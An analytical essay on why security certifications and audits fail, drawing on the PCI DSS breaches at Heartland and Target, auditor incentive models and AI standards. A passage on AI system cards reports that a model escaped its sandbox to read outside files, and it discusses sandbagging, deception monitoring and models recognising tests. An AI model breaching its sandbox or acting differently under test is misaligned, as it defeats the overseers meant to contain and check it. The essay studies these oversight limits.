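Stevens and colleagues had trouble reporting their findings because none of the standards had a clear process for telling its drafters about a security flaw. They did get one change made to PCI DSS.

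### Visible effort and hidden effort

A list of requirements also changes where a company puts its effort. New York's compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for those three auditors. One organisation that worked with Stevens and colleagues had assigned a tenth of its workforce to compliance. Some of that work makes data safer, but some takes people away from work that would have helped more.

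A small model shows when the trade is a bad one. Let v be the effort an assessor can see, such as written policies and completed reviews. Let h be hidden effort, such as the afternoon an engineer spends chasing an odd entry in a log. Suppose that

security = √v + √h

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of visible or hidden effort helps less than the one before. A certificate rewards only visible effort (v), and firms that want the certificate put in nine units of visible effort and one of hidden effort.

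| Firm | Visible effort | Hidden effort | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful firm without the certificate | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| Middling firm without the certificate | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Careless firm without the certificate | 2 | 2 | 2.83 |
| Any of them with the certificate | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |

The careful firm becomes less secure, although an assessor now sees nearly twice as much effort as before. The careless firm becomes much more secure. The middling firm puts in two more units of effort and is exactly as secure as before.

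The careless firm gains only because it does more work in total. If it stuck to its four units and moved nine-tenths of them into visible work, its security would drop from 2.83 to 2.53. So a certificate can raise the floor if customers or the law push weak firms to spend more, but it does harm if those firms just rearrange what they were already doing. (Whether certified firms really do better is a matter for data, which no model can supply.)

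The numbers are invented, but the idea comes from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. In 1991 they analysed jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest, so a fixed wage can sometimes work better. A standard example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who so spends less time on anything the test leaves out.

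The formula is too simple in at least two ways. It treats the two kinds of effort as separate, but preparing for an audit may well turn up a forgotten server that an engineer then fixes. It also assumes that all visible effort does some good, and forced password changes suggest otherwise. Drafters can improve the tradeoff by finding ways to check work that was previously hidden. For instance, an assessor could add a fictitious employee to a manager's account list before the six-monthly review to see whether the manager reads the list.

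### What AI standards require

ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI published in 2023, is mostly about process. A company must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess its risks, consider how its systems could affect people and society, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data, suppliers and information for users. The controls also require the company to define and document how it will test whether its AI systems work as intended, and by what criteria, but the company chooses the tests and the pass mark itself. In principle, a company that accepts harmful answers to one dangerous request in a hundred and another that accepts one in ten could both conform.

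One reason to leave this open is that the standard has to fit both a hospital that buys a scheduling tool and a company that trains frontier models. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* reports that, according to experts on gene editing and nanoscience, risk thresholds in their fields are hard to set in the abstract, and risks become easier to assess once someone puts the technology to a particular use.

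AIUC-1 is narrower than ISO/IEC 42001 and focuses more on behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that ties certification to insurance, launched it in 2025 for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Many of its requirements also concern process, such as having a plan for incidents. Others call for outside testers to attack the agent, look for harmful or made-up answers, and check whether it misuses its tools. An assessor therefore gets some evidence of what the product did when somebody tried to make it fail, which an assessor under ISO/IEC 42001 may not.

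In October 2026 the AICPA, the accountants' institute that designed SOC 2, teamed up with AIUC to offer a certification for AI. They describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. The accountants bring long experience of assurance work, but a review of business risk could cover some harms well and barely cover others. If a customer-service agent invents a refund policy, the company that deployed it loses money. If a model helps a stranger make a weapon, most of the harm falls on people who never did business with anyone involved. A reader therefore needs to see which harms the certification covers.

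Companies can also decline to seek any of these certificates. RAND drew on compliance regimes in the nuclear, chemical and healthcare industries to suggest how governments could improve security at frontier AI developers. It says such a regime needs capable institutions, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement, as well as requirements.

AI requirements drafted now may last a long time. Baker told Microsoft that early design choices often carry the "DNA" of their historical moment, and experts from all eight fields in Microsoft's project agreed that such choices are hard to undo. The Orange Book built its requirements around military secrecy labels just as computing was about to become mostly civilian. A standard built around what chatbots say could similarly become outdated as agents do more of the work.

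### Safety tests that measure something else

Requirements for tested behaviour are only as good as the tests. In 2024 Ren, Basart and colleagues published *Safetywashing*, a study of benchmarks used to measure AI safety. For each of dozens of language models, they combined scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. Then they checked how closely each safety benchmark tracked that score.

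Scores on many AI safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capabilities. One example was TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. A developer could raise its score on such a benchmark by training a larger model in the usual way, then announce progress on safety without having worked on it. Researchers have called this safetywashing. But scores for social bias had little to do with capability, and more capable models tended to look less safe on a test of dangerous knowledge.

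The models in the study are long out of date, and a high correlation doesn't make a benchmark worthless. A model that knows more medicine probably gives less dangerous medical advice. But competition already pushes companies to make that improvement, so requiring a certain score on the benchmark would add little.

Ren and another group of colleagues followed this up in 2025 with MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from knowledge. It first establishes what a model answers without pressure, then gives the model a reason to answer differently, and counts a lie only when the model contradicts its earlier answer. Larger models got more facts right but were no more honest. A standard based on the older kind of test would probably have scored them higher.

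## What an audit examines, and when

Even a good test shows a buyer only the state of the tested systems at the time. An assessor examines some of a company's machines for a few days or weeks a year, while an attacker can try any of them at any time. Thieves stole huge amounts of card data from two American companies, Heartland Payment Systems in 2008 and Target in 2013. Assessors had recently found both companies compliant with PCI DSS. In both cases the thieves got in through a part of the network that didn't handle card payments.

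### Sample, scope and date

Suppose a company has 400 servers and has neglected four of them. An assessor who examines 20 servers at random will miss all four about 81 percent of the time. If the company has neglected 40 servers, the same size sample will miss them all only about 12 percent of the time. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting widespread neglect than at finding a few neglected servers, even though an attacker can scan all 400 and needs only one.

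Somebody also has to decide the audit's scope, meaning which systems could affect the security of card data. A company has an incentive to argue that its payment network is separate from everything else, because each machine outside the scope is one less to assess. If the separation is weaker than the network diagram suggests, an attacker can start from a machine that no assessor examined.

The date of an audit matters because companies change and because they prepare. Verizon assesses businesses against PCI DSS and investigates breaches. According to its *2016 Payment Security Report* (2016), a pass means only that the assessor found no evidence of non-compliance during the assessment. Companies often have an interim assessment first and then repair whatever failed, which took 90 days on average. The final report usually comes after the repairs, so customers learn how the company looked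 when it may have been more compliant than usual.

Verizon found that most companies fall out of compliance within three to nine months of passing an audit. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* reports that 55.4 percent of the companies Verizon assessed in 2016 were fully compliant at the interim stage, the first time the share had exceeded half. By 2019 full compliance had dropped to just under 28 percent, according to American Banker's *Full PCI compliance dips while security threats mount*. These figures make companies look worse than they are, because a single failed control rules out full compliance. In 2016 the average company had 94.2 percent of its controls in place. Verizon also earns money from compliance work, so it benefits if companies think they need more of it.

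### Heartland's old web form

Heartland carried card transactions from more than 250,000 merchants to the card networks. Its chief executive, Bob Carr, described the breach at a workshop in August 2009, and Cheney (2010) wrote up his account in *Heartland Payment Systems* for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia.

The weak point was a web form whose code was about eight years old. It was open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text and the website runs them. Heartland's annual internal and external audits had missed the flaw, and so had its continuous monitoring.

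Intruders used the form in late 2007 to get into Heartland's corporate network. Heartland processed card payments on a separate network, and the intruders spent almost six months trying to reach it, hiding their activity and evading several antivirus programs. Then they installed a sniffer, a program that copies data as it moves through a network. It collected card numbers, expiry dates and some cardholders' names. Kaplan, in *Change of heart*, points out that PCI DSS did not require companies to encrypt card data on their own private networks, which is where the thieves were collecting it.

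Assessors had found Heartland compliant several times while the flaw was there. The last time before the theft was April 30, 2008, when the intruders had been inside the corporate network for about four months. Carr told Kaplan that the sniffer began collecting card data about two weeks later.

Heartland found the theft in January 2009. In Dark Reading's *Heartland CEO On Why Retailers Keep Getting Breached*, Carr recalls that three forensics teams had failed to find the problem, and that the company received a clean bill of health on the Friday before it discovered the breach. The thieves had taken nearly 130 million records. Heartland immediately lost half its market value, and by August it had spent more than $32 million on legal fees, settlements and other costs.

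In CIO's *Heartland CEO on Data Breach*, Carr called the assessors' audits "of no value whatsoever." Five years later, he told the Star Tribune, a Minneapolis newspaper, that the assessors, from the Chicago firm Trustwave, had overlooked one of Heartland's data centres (*Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others*, 2014). But he also said he didn't think even a proper assessment could have prevented the breach.

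Carr's two statements are compatible. If Trustwave did miss a data centre, it certified a building it had never examined, which is a serious failure of scope. But the thieves came in through a web form, and Carr didn't claim that the missing data centre had helped them. His view that a correct assessment would have failed too is plausible, since even specialists looking for an intruder couldn't find one.

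Carr was not a neutral witness, since Heartland faced 28 class-action lawsuits and its contract with Trustwave prevented it from suing the firm. Trustwave's chief executive told Kaplan that the PCI Security Standards Council had never notified him of any fault in the firm's work. The Council's general manager said he had no evidence of a problem with the assessor. Threatpost's *Open Letter to Heartland CEO Robert Carr* (2009) argued that Carr had misunderstood the assessor's job, which is to check a company against the standard, not to protect it from attack. The letter is right about the job, but an assessor who misses a data centre has not properly checked the company against the standard.

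Carr told the Philadelphia workshop that auditors need a wide enough scope to notice when a thief could reach the payment network from another network. He also wanted assessors to tell each other about new methods of attack. Thieves had already stolen card data in transit from Hannaford Brothers, in a breach announced in early 2008, and Carr said they had used the method many times since. Better sharing might have alerted Heartland's assessors, but he suspected that competition and concern for clients' privacy discouraged it.

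### Target's refrigeration contractor

Target passed its assessment in September 2013. It later told investors that the assessor had found "the portion of our network that handles payment card information" compliant, but the thieves started outside that portion.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack. The committee's staff wrote it from press reports and expert analyses before Target had finished its own investigation, so some steps are uncertain. Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania, could log in to Target's network to send bills and manage projects. Thieves sent Fazio infected emails and stole its login details. Fazio reportedly relied on a free anti-malware program that didn't provide real-time protection.

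The thieves entered Target's network on November 12. PCI DSS required a second proof of identity for remote access to payment networks, but Fazio's login probably led to a billing system outside the payment system. Target rarely asked minor contractors for a second proof. It's unclear how the thieves reached the tills from there, but they had infected most of them by November 30. Their software copied card details from a till's memory before the till sent them on for processing.

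Target's antivirus software identified suspicious activity around November 28, and a separate detection system raised urgent alerts each time the thieves installed software to move customer data out. Target's security staff didn't respond, and they had not let the system delete the malware automatically. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", so if false alarms were frequent, staff may have taken it for another one. The data began to leave on December 2, and Target learned of the breach from the Justice Department ten days later. The thieves took about 40 million card numbers and the names and contact details of up to 70 million customers.

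An assessor can confirm in September that a company has a detection system and that it is switched on. It's much harder to tell whether staff will respond to the right alert on a busy weekend in November. An unannounced drill would give some idea.

Days after the breach became public, Target hired Verizon to attack its network from the inside. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained the confidential results, which Target would neither confirm nor deny. Verizon's consultants found no controls limiting their access to any system, including the tills. They once reached the tills by taking over a deli meat scale in a different store. They cracked 86 percent of 547,470 passwords within a week. Target had a password policy, but staff weren't following it. It also had a scanning programme, but staff fixed the weaknesses it found late or not at all.

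The meat scale shows the problem with the assessment's scope. Assessing only the part of the network that handled cards made sense if barriers separated it from the rest. If a scale can reach a till, an attacker can treat the scale as part of the card network, even when the diagram places it outside. Verizon began its tests nearly three months after the assessment, so they don't prove that the barriers were missing in September. But so many weaknesses seem unlikely to have all appeared in that time.

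In February 2014 Verizon's consultants attacked again, this time from the internet, and could not take control of any system they tested. Target had made repairs by then, but where the test started probably mattered too. Anyone who saw only the February results would have thought Target was well protected.

Whether Target's assessor did anything wrong remains disputed. The Star Tribune reported that Trustwave had also approved Target, but neither company would comment. Two banks, Trustmark and Green Bank, sued both companies and alleged that Trustwave had failed to discover the breach in time. In IBTimes UK's *Card Security Firm Trustwave Denies Responsibility in Target Data Breach*, Trustwave's chief executive replies that Target had not outsourced its security to the firm and that Trustwave did not monitor Target's network. Trustmark then withdrew its claims, though it remained free to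 file them again. The denial concerns monitoring, and neither it nor the withdrawal shows whether the September assessment was adequate.

### Were the breached companies ever compliant?

The card industry's standard reply to cases like these is that the company was not compliant when it was breached. Two months after Heartland announced its breach, Visa (2009) said that investigators had never found an exception. Visa's chief risk officer said that Heartland would have avoided the theft if it had maintained its compliance, according to Computerworld's *Post-breach criticism of PCI standard misplaced*. Likewise, Verizon investigated nearly 300 card breaches between 2010 and 2016 and found that none of the companies was fully compliant at the time of the breach.

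Vijayan (2015) attributes a bolder version of the argument to the PCI Council. In this version, fully compliant companies cannot be breached, so a breached company can't have been compliant. He admits that this sounds circular but notes that Verizon's data seem to support it. However, after the Target breach, a Council spokesman told the Star Tribune that "Compliance does not equal security." If that's true, fully compliant companies should sometimes be breached.

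One reason they never seem to is that full compliance is very hard. Verizon counted 405 test procedures in the standard. If a company had a 99 percent chance of passing each one independently, it would pass all 405 less than 2 percent of the time. Real companies do better than that because failures tend to cluster. Still, an investigator with enough time has a good chance of finding at least one failure at almost any company.

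Investigators also search harder after a breach than assessors do before one, and they know there is something to find. Rich Mogull, a security consultant, told Kaplan that they "always find something wrong." Target told investors that it expected to be found non-compliant, even though it had passed in September. Money also depends on the finding. *Retailers Beware* (2019), a guide from the law firm Alston & Bird, explains that card brands can levy substantial charges on a breached company, generally when an investigator has found a deficiency under PCI DSS and enough cards are at risk.

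Verizon's 300 cases are also weaker evidence than they look. Only about 9 percent of the breached companies it studied between 2010 and 2015 had validated their compliance beforehand. If the same share applies to all 300, only about 27 were companies that had passed. Verizon's *Data Breaches Linked to Lack of PCI Standards Compliance* (2015) reports that 28 percent of companies are still fully compliant less than a year after they pass. At that rate, seven or eight of the 27 should have been compliant when they were breached, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 7,000.

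So bad luck doesn't explain the record. Either compliance protects companies, or investigators apply a stricter test after a breach than assessors do in an ordinary year. Both are probably true, but these figures can't show how much each contributes.

Comparisons between breached companies and others are more useful. Security Magazine reports that Verizon found breached companies were 50 percent less likely to be compliant than its assessment customers, which is a much weaker claim than "never" and easier to believe. Among the breached companies Verizon investigated between 2010 and 2016, 80.1 percent failed the requirement to protect stored card data, while only 23 percent of the companies it assessed in 2016 failed it at the interim stage. The two groups differ in other ways, since most of the breached companies had never validated their compliance. But the comparison does test the standard,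 because it could have come out the other way.

To show that non-compliance explains a breach, investigators need to name the requirement the company failed and show that the failure came before the theft and helped the thief. Verizon says some of the failures it found were in controls that were material to the breaches, which is the right kind of evidence. If any failure counted as an explanation, however small and whenever it began, no breach could count against the standard.

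Heartland's case is hard to judge by these criteria. Visa and MasterCard said that a change in the two weeks between the assessment and the theft had put the company out of compliance, but in Kaplan's account neither says what changed. American Banker also reported that Heartland had fallen out of compliance after April. If the failure was the web form, Heartland had been non-compliant for years and its assessors had passed it anyway. A lapse in May 2008 can't explain how the intruders entered the corporate network the previous winter, though it might have let them cross to the payment network. The card brands could be right, but outsiders can't tell without knowing which requirement Heartland failed.

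The Council's general manager made much the same demand of Heartland. He told Kaplan that if the programme was at fault, he would expect the company to point to the exact requirement that was wrong. That is a fair demand to make of both sides.

Critics of certification can misuse the numbers too. The Star Tribune counted at least six other companies that suffered breaches after clean reviews from Trustwave, but Trustwave had carried out thousands of assessments. A company that passes every year will have passed within the 12 months before any breach, and by chance alone about one breach in six would come within two months of a pass.

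Even if the industry's defence is entirely true, it mostly supports the standard rather than the certificate. Customers could see that Heartland had passed in April 2008, but not whether it met every requirement in May. If companies can be out of compliance within two weeks of passing, or can pass without ever having complied, a customer can't safely treat a pass as proof that a company complies today.

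### A system card for one model in two versions

AI companies also choose which systems and what period their reports cover. In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1. According to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, they are the same underlying model, but Fable has added classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous uses. Anthropic's main findings about risk and behaviour are about Mythos, although the public gets Fable.

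This is the cautious choice when testing for dangerous abilities, because Fable is the same model as Mythos with more restrictions. If Mythos can't help somebody make a weapon, Fable can't either. But tests of Mythos can't show whether Fable's classifiers work, so the classifiers need to be attacked in separate tests. Developers also connect models to email accounts, databases and other tools that may not have been part of any test, and the danger may lie in one of those connections, as with Target's tills.

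A company can also change its safeguards after the tests. Anthropic did so with the previous version, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and amended that system card to explain that some concerns it had raised about the model's welfare applied to an earlier version of the safeguards. In another correction, Anthropic admitted that it had described a change to one benchmark's grading that had not yet been applied to the published scores. A public list of corrections is better than what most customers of a PCI-compliant company receive, because readers can see which statements are out of date.

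The length of testing matters partly because it limits how many trials the testers can run. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So after 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. A model that answers ten million requests a day could still fail 10,000 times a day. This estimate also assumes that the trials resemble real use. They may not, because malicious users will look for requests the testers didn't try, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

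Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 has similar limits. It found some unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs, and Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. A rate just under that threshold would still mean almost 1,000 such actions in ten million outputs. The monitoring found no cases of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, or of long-term strategic deception. How reassuring that is depends on how many cases the monitoring would miss, as with the TSA's count of confiscated items.

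Access determines what outside testers can find. One of Anthropic's partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low severity but still published it. The partner discovered the flaw only because it could run the model with tools and inspect its actions. A tester who could only type questions into a chat window would probably have missed it. It therefore matters how many days outside testers had, whether they could see the model's reasoning, and whether the safeguards were on.

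Companies also release new versions faster than an annual audit could follow. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November. To keep up, a company may assess only what has changed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the new card's treatment of alignment risk as a "delta", an update to an earlier assessment. This avoids repeating work, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over, and someone has to judge correctly which changes matter.

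Tests before release may also come too late, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models had already helped its engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A model doing this kind of work could damage a company's systems, or copy data out of them, weeks before anyone publishes a system card. The monitoring results for Mythos 5.1 appeared in the card for its release, so they presumably cover some use before then. But monitoring finds a problem only once the model is in use.

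OpenAI has added an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff start to use it, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. The overview also describes monitoring of everything the model does in internal use, including its written reasoning. A test just before public release would miss this period of internal use. To judge how much protection the evaluation gives, outsiders would need to know what result would block a model, who can overrule that decision, and whether the evaluation has ever blocked a model.

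## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An outside auditor could ask an AI company questions like these on the public's behalf. In most industries, though, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that gives clients failing results may lose them to a more lenient competitor.

### When a false pass pays

Suppose an auditor discovers a serious failure at a client worth $40,000 a year. Reporting it may cost the auditor the client. Issuing a pass keeps the client, but somebody may later find out that the pass was false. Let F be the business the auditor loses by failing the client, L the auditor's loss if the false pass comes to light, and p the chance that it does. On average a false pass costs the auditor p × L, so an auditor who cares only about money will report the failure only if

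p × L > F

L might include legal costs and the loss of other clients and a licence to practise. If L is $1 million, the chance of discovery has to exceed 4 percent.

A false pass usually comes to light only after several other things have happened. Suppose thieves breach one in ten falsely passed clients, investigators find the failure the auditor hid in half of those cases, and the auditor suffers the $1 million loss in half of those. A false pass then has a 2.5 percent chance of leading to the loss, so it costs the auditor $25,000 on average, less than the $40,000 it saves.

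Laziness is harder to deter than lying. Suppose thorough work costs $15,000 more per client than a quick look, and one client in ten has a serious failure that only thorough work would find. For every ten clients, an auditor who takes the quick look saves $150,000 and keeps the $40,000 client it would have had to fail, for a total gain of $190,000. Thorough work would pay only if the one false pass had more than a 19 percent chance of costing the auditor $1 million. The lazy auditor can also truthfully say that it saw nothing wrong.

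The formula leaves out a lot. Many auditors would refuse to sign a false report at any price, and some clients want a strict auditor because their own customers trust its certificates. A big firm also has more clients to lose, which raises L. Still, the formula is useful for comparing real arrangements, because each changes how much an auditor loses by being strict, how likely a false report is to be discovered, or how much the auditor loses if it is.

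### Auditors with little to lose

Trustwave passed Heartland and, according to the Star Tribune, Target. A former Trustwave assessor told the newspaper that he had done about one assessment a week and that bonuses grew with the number an assessor finished in a quarter (*Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others*). An assessor with a $100,000 salary could earn another $30,000 to $50,000 a year in bonuses. He said he routinely saw errors in the firm's audits and left because quality control was so poor.

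This account comes from one anonymous man who still worked in the industry, and Trustwave declined to comment. The bonus he described rewarded speed rather than leniency, but failing a client takes time because the assessor has to document the problem, wait for repairs and test again. An assessor whose bonus depends on volume therefore has a reason to pass clients quickly.

Other people in the industry told the Star Tribune that Trustwave sold cheap audits in the hope of selling the same clients more lucrative security services. If so, F was larger than the audit fee, since a client angry about failing could take all its business elsewhere. Most assessors' contracts limited their liability, which reduced L. Discovery was also unlikely, because Visa and MasterCard kept secret which assessor had examined which merchant, so outsiders couldn't work out how often each assessor's clients suffered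 breaches. The PCI Council would not disclose complaints or past sanctions either.

An assessor could still lose a client after a breach. Trustwave passed the card processor RBS WorldPay in July 2008. Thieves hacked it about three months later, and WorldPay's general counsel told the newspaper that the company didn't use Trustwave again.

The National Security Agency carried out Orange Book evaluations itself. Under the Common Criteria, and under FIPS 140, a US standard for encryption equipment, the manufacturer chooses and pays a commercial lab. A government body licenses the labs to try to keep them honest, and it issues each certificate on the basis of the lab's report. In *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) reported that they knew of no lab that had ever lost its licence, while labs with high standards complained that their strictness had lost them business.

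Their most striking example is the Ingenico i3300, a terminal on which shoppers typed their PINs. A thief only had to cut a small hole in the case, hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried unencrypted PINs and card details, and hide a listening device in a compartment at the back. Yet the terminal's advertising cited a Common Criteria evaluation, and the criteria for such terminals required them to resist this kind of tampering.

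A licensed lab had examined the terminal, but no government body had checked the lab's work. The trade body for UK banks ran its own version of the scheme, in which it called products "evaluated" rather than "certified". Murdoch and colleagues couldn't find out which lab had done the evaluation or get a copy of its report. When nobody can identify the lab, a poor evaluation can't damage its reputation.

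A manufacturer can also choose which part of a product the lab examines. IBM's 4758, a device that banks used to guard their encryption keys, received the highest FIPS 140 level for its hardware and core software. The evaluation did not cover the IBM program that banks ran on the device to control who could do what with the keys. An attacker could have the device make two short keys, work out their values by trying every possibility, which took two days in 2001, and join them into one long key that the device accepted as strong. The device would then export its other keys encrypted with a key the attacker already knew, even though the hardware worked as certified.

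The people who suffered from weak certification often had no part in buying it. When bank customers disputed withdrawals, some banks accused them of carelessness or fraud and cited the payment system's certification as evidence, often without disclosing the report. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that manufacturers perhaps shouldn't be free to choose the lab when other people have to rely on the result.

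### An online shop with 35 deliberate flaws

Under the card industry's rules, most small merchants fill in a questionnaire instead of meeting an assessor, and every three months they have a company scan their website from outside. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) tested these scans on an online shop built with 35 deliberate flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of them from outside, and the rules required a merchant to fix 26 of those to pass.

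The researchers signed up with six scanning companies as ordinary customers. After each scan, they fixed only what the company required and ordered another scan, until the shop passed. All six companies passed it with serious flaws still in place.

| Scanner | Approved by the PCI Council | Price | Flaws detected, out of 29 | Flaws remaining when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
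| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 1 | Yes | $2,995 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 4 | Yes | $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

Scanners 1 and 4 ran on the same system, so a merchant who paid $2,995 got the same result as one who paid $495.

Some of the misses were probably honest, because flaws that allow SQL injection, the kind of attack that let thieves into Heartland, are hard to detect from outside. None of the six scanners found either of the shop's two such flaws, although the shop's records show that the scanners looked for them. The researchers also tried four general website scanners. One found one of the two flaws, and the other three found neither.

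All six scanners detected that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database. The Council's guidelines treat this as an automatic failure, but four of the six companies passed the shop anyway. Lack of skill can't explain why a company would excuse a flaw its scanner had detected. The companies may have misread the guidelines or set up their software carelessly, and this kind of experiment can't establish a motive. But Rahaman and colleagues point out that a scanning company might well earn more by being lenient, because merchants who keep failing get frustrated and leave.

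Several of the scanning companies also forbid customers to publish test results, so the researchers withheld the companies' names. Merchants therefore can't use the study to choose a rigorous scan, and the most lenient company lost no customers because of it.

The PCI Council told the researchers that it routinely warns or removes scanning companies after feedback from their customers. Such feedback is a weak safeguard against leniency, since few merchants will complain about an easy pass. Scanning companies must also pass a test before the Council approves them, and the Council said it keeps changing the test so they can't learn the answers.

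Rahaman and colleagues then ran a gentler scan on 1,203 real websites that accepted card payments and found that 86 percent had at least one flaw that should have made them fail. The researchers assumed that most had passed a scan, because banks require one, but some banks may not have been checking.

### Changing the auditors' incentives in Gujarat

The auditors in these cases behaved as the formula predicts, but the cases don't show that different incentives would have made the audits better. Testing that requires changing the incentives for some auditors and not for others. Economists did this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories that could pollute heavily must have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results. The state's pollution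 regulator approved the changes and was part of the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

Under the existing system, an auditor could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any auditor who filed false reports. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and an audit could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the usual cost of visiting the plant three times, taking the samples and having a laboratory analyse them. The economists concluded that auditors often skipped some of the readings.

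The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions over two years. The researchers picked half of them at random and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Technicians from an independent agency repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
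- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the technicians'.

At the ordinary plants, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, where they looked plausible. False reports were 80 percent less common at the plants with the new arrangements. Auditors who worked for both kinds of plant reported more truthfully under the new arrangements, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

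The plants then cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made most of the cuts. The lower emissions matter more than the honest paperwork. Many auditing reforms produce better reports, but researchers can rarely show that they improved anything else.

Random assignment and central payment brought F in the formula close to zero, because a plant could no longer dismiss its auditor. The repeat readings raised p, and the accuracy payments raised L. With the invented figures from earlier, a 20 percent chance of discovery would deter a false pass and would be just enough to deter laziness.

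Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped in the second year. They also warn that the results may not hold in other industries or countries. An important difference is that chimney readings are easier to check than assessments based on interviews. A second technician can repeat a reading from the same place, but a second assessor might interview different staff and reasonably reach a different judgement.

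Some AI audits could be rechecked, as a chimney measurement can. If a company keeps an exact copy of the model that an auditor tested, another evaluator can repeat a random sample of the tests. It would be much harder to recheck a conclusion that the company's safety staff have enough influence over its decisions.

Duflo and colleagues discuss a more pessimistic view from psychologists, that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests can't be impartial even if they try. The Gujarat results don't refute this, because the experiment loosened those ties by assigning auditors at random, as well as changing their pay. But the results show that auditors who file false reports under one set of rules can file much more accurate ones under another.

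### The accusations against Delve

Software firms now sell help to companies that want a certificate, organising their evidence and introducing them to an auditor. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells this service for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and other standards. It promised to use AI to get companies through the process in days, and it raised $32 million in July 2025.

In March 2026, an anonymous employee of one of Delve's customers accused the company of faking compliance (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). Someone had earlier emailed several hundred customers to say that Delve had left their audit reports in a publicly accessible spreadsheet. The writer, who worked with people at other customers, says the leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. The writer also alleges that Delve drafted the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had independently reviewed the evidence, and that the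 audit firms then signed the reports.

The article also alleges that Delve supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, which a customer could adopt with a click. It says Delve gave each customer a web page listing the customer's security measures, complete before the customer had done any of the work. According to deepdelver, more than 99 percent of Delve's customers over six months went through just two audit firms.

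Delve denies the accusations. According to deepdelver, Delve rejected all of them when customers asked and blamed jealous competitors who wanted to discredit it.

An anonymous article is weaker evidence than a finding by a court or a professional body, and the writer has a reason to blame Delve, since the writer's own company accepted the paperwork. Similarities between the reports prove little by themselves, because SOC 2 reports follow a common format and small companies that use the same software may well have similar controls. It would be much stronger evidence if a draft containing the auditor's conclusions was older than the evidence it claimed to assess, or if companies with quite different systems had word-for-word the same test results. If deepdelver is right about the drafts, the firm that helped customers prepare for the examination also wrote the auditor's conclusions, which accountants'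 independence rules are meant to prevent.

The article's writer also says that their company, as a Delve customer, adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. According to the writer, Delve first asked for $15,000 but lowered the price to $6,000 when the company mentioned a competitor. Delve also included ISO 27001 and a penetration test, in which testers try to break into a system, at no extra charge. By this account, the two sides bargained over price and speed, neither pressed for a more thorough audit, and the people who would later rely on the report had no part in the negotiation.

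Whatever the truth about Delve, this kind of go-between can make an auditor less independent. Suppose a software firm sends an auditor 300 clients a year, each worth $2,000. An auditor who fails too many of them risks losing all the referrals, so F may be closer to $600,000 than to $2,000. If L is still $1 million, the chance of discovery has to exceed 60 percent.

Days after the accusations appeared, malware hit LiteLLM, a software project that helps developers connect their programs to AI models. LiteLLM had obtained its certification through Delve. The timing doesn't show that a sound audit would have prevented the attack.

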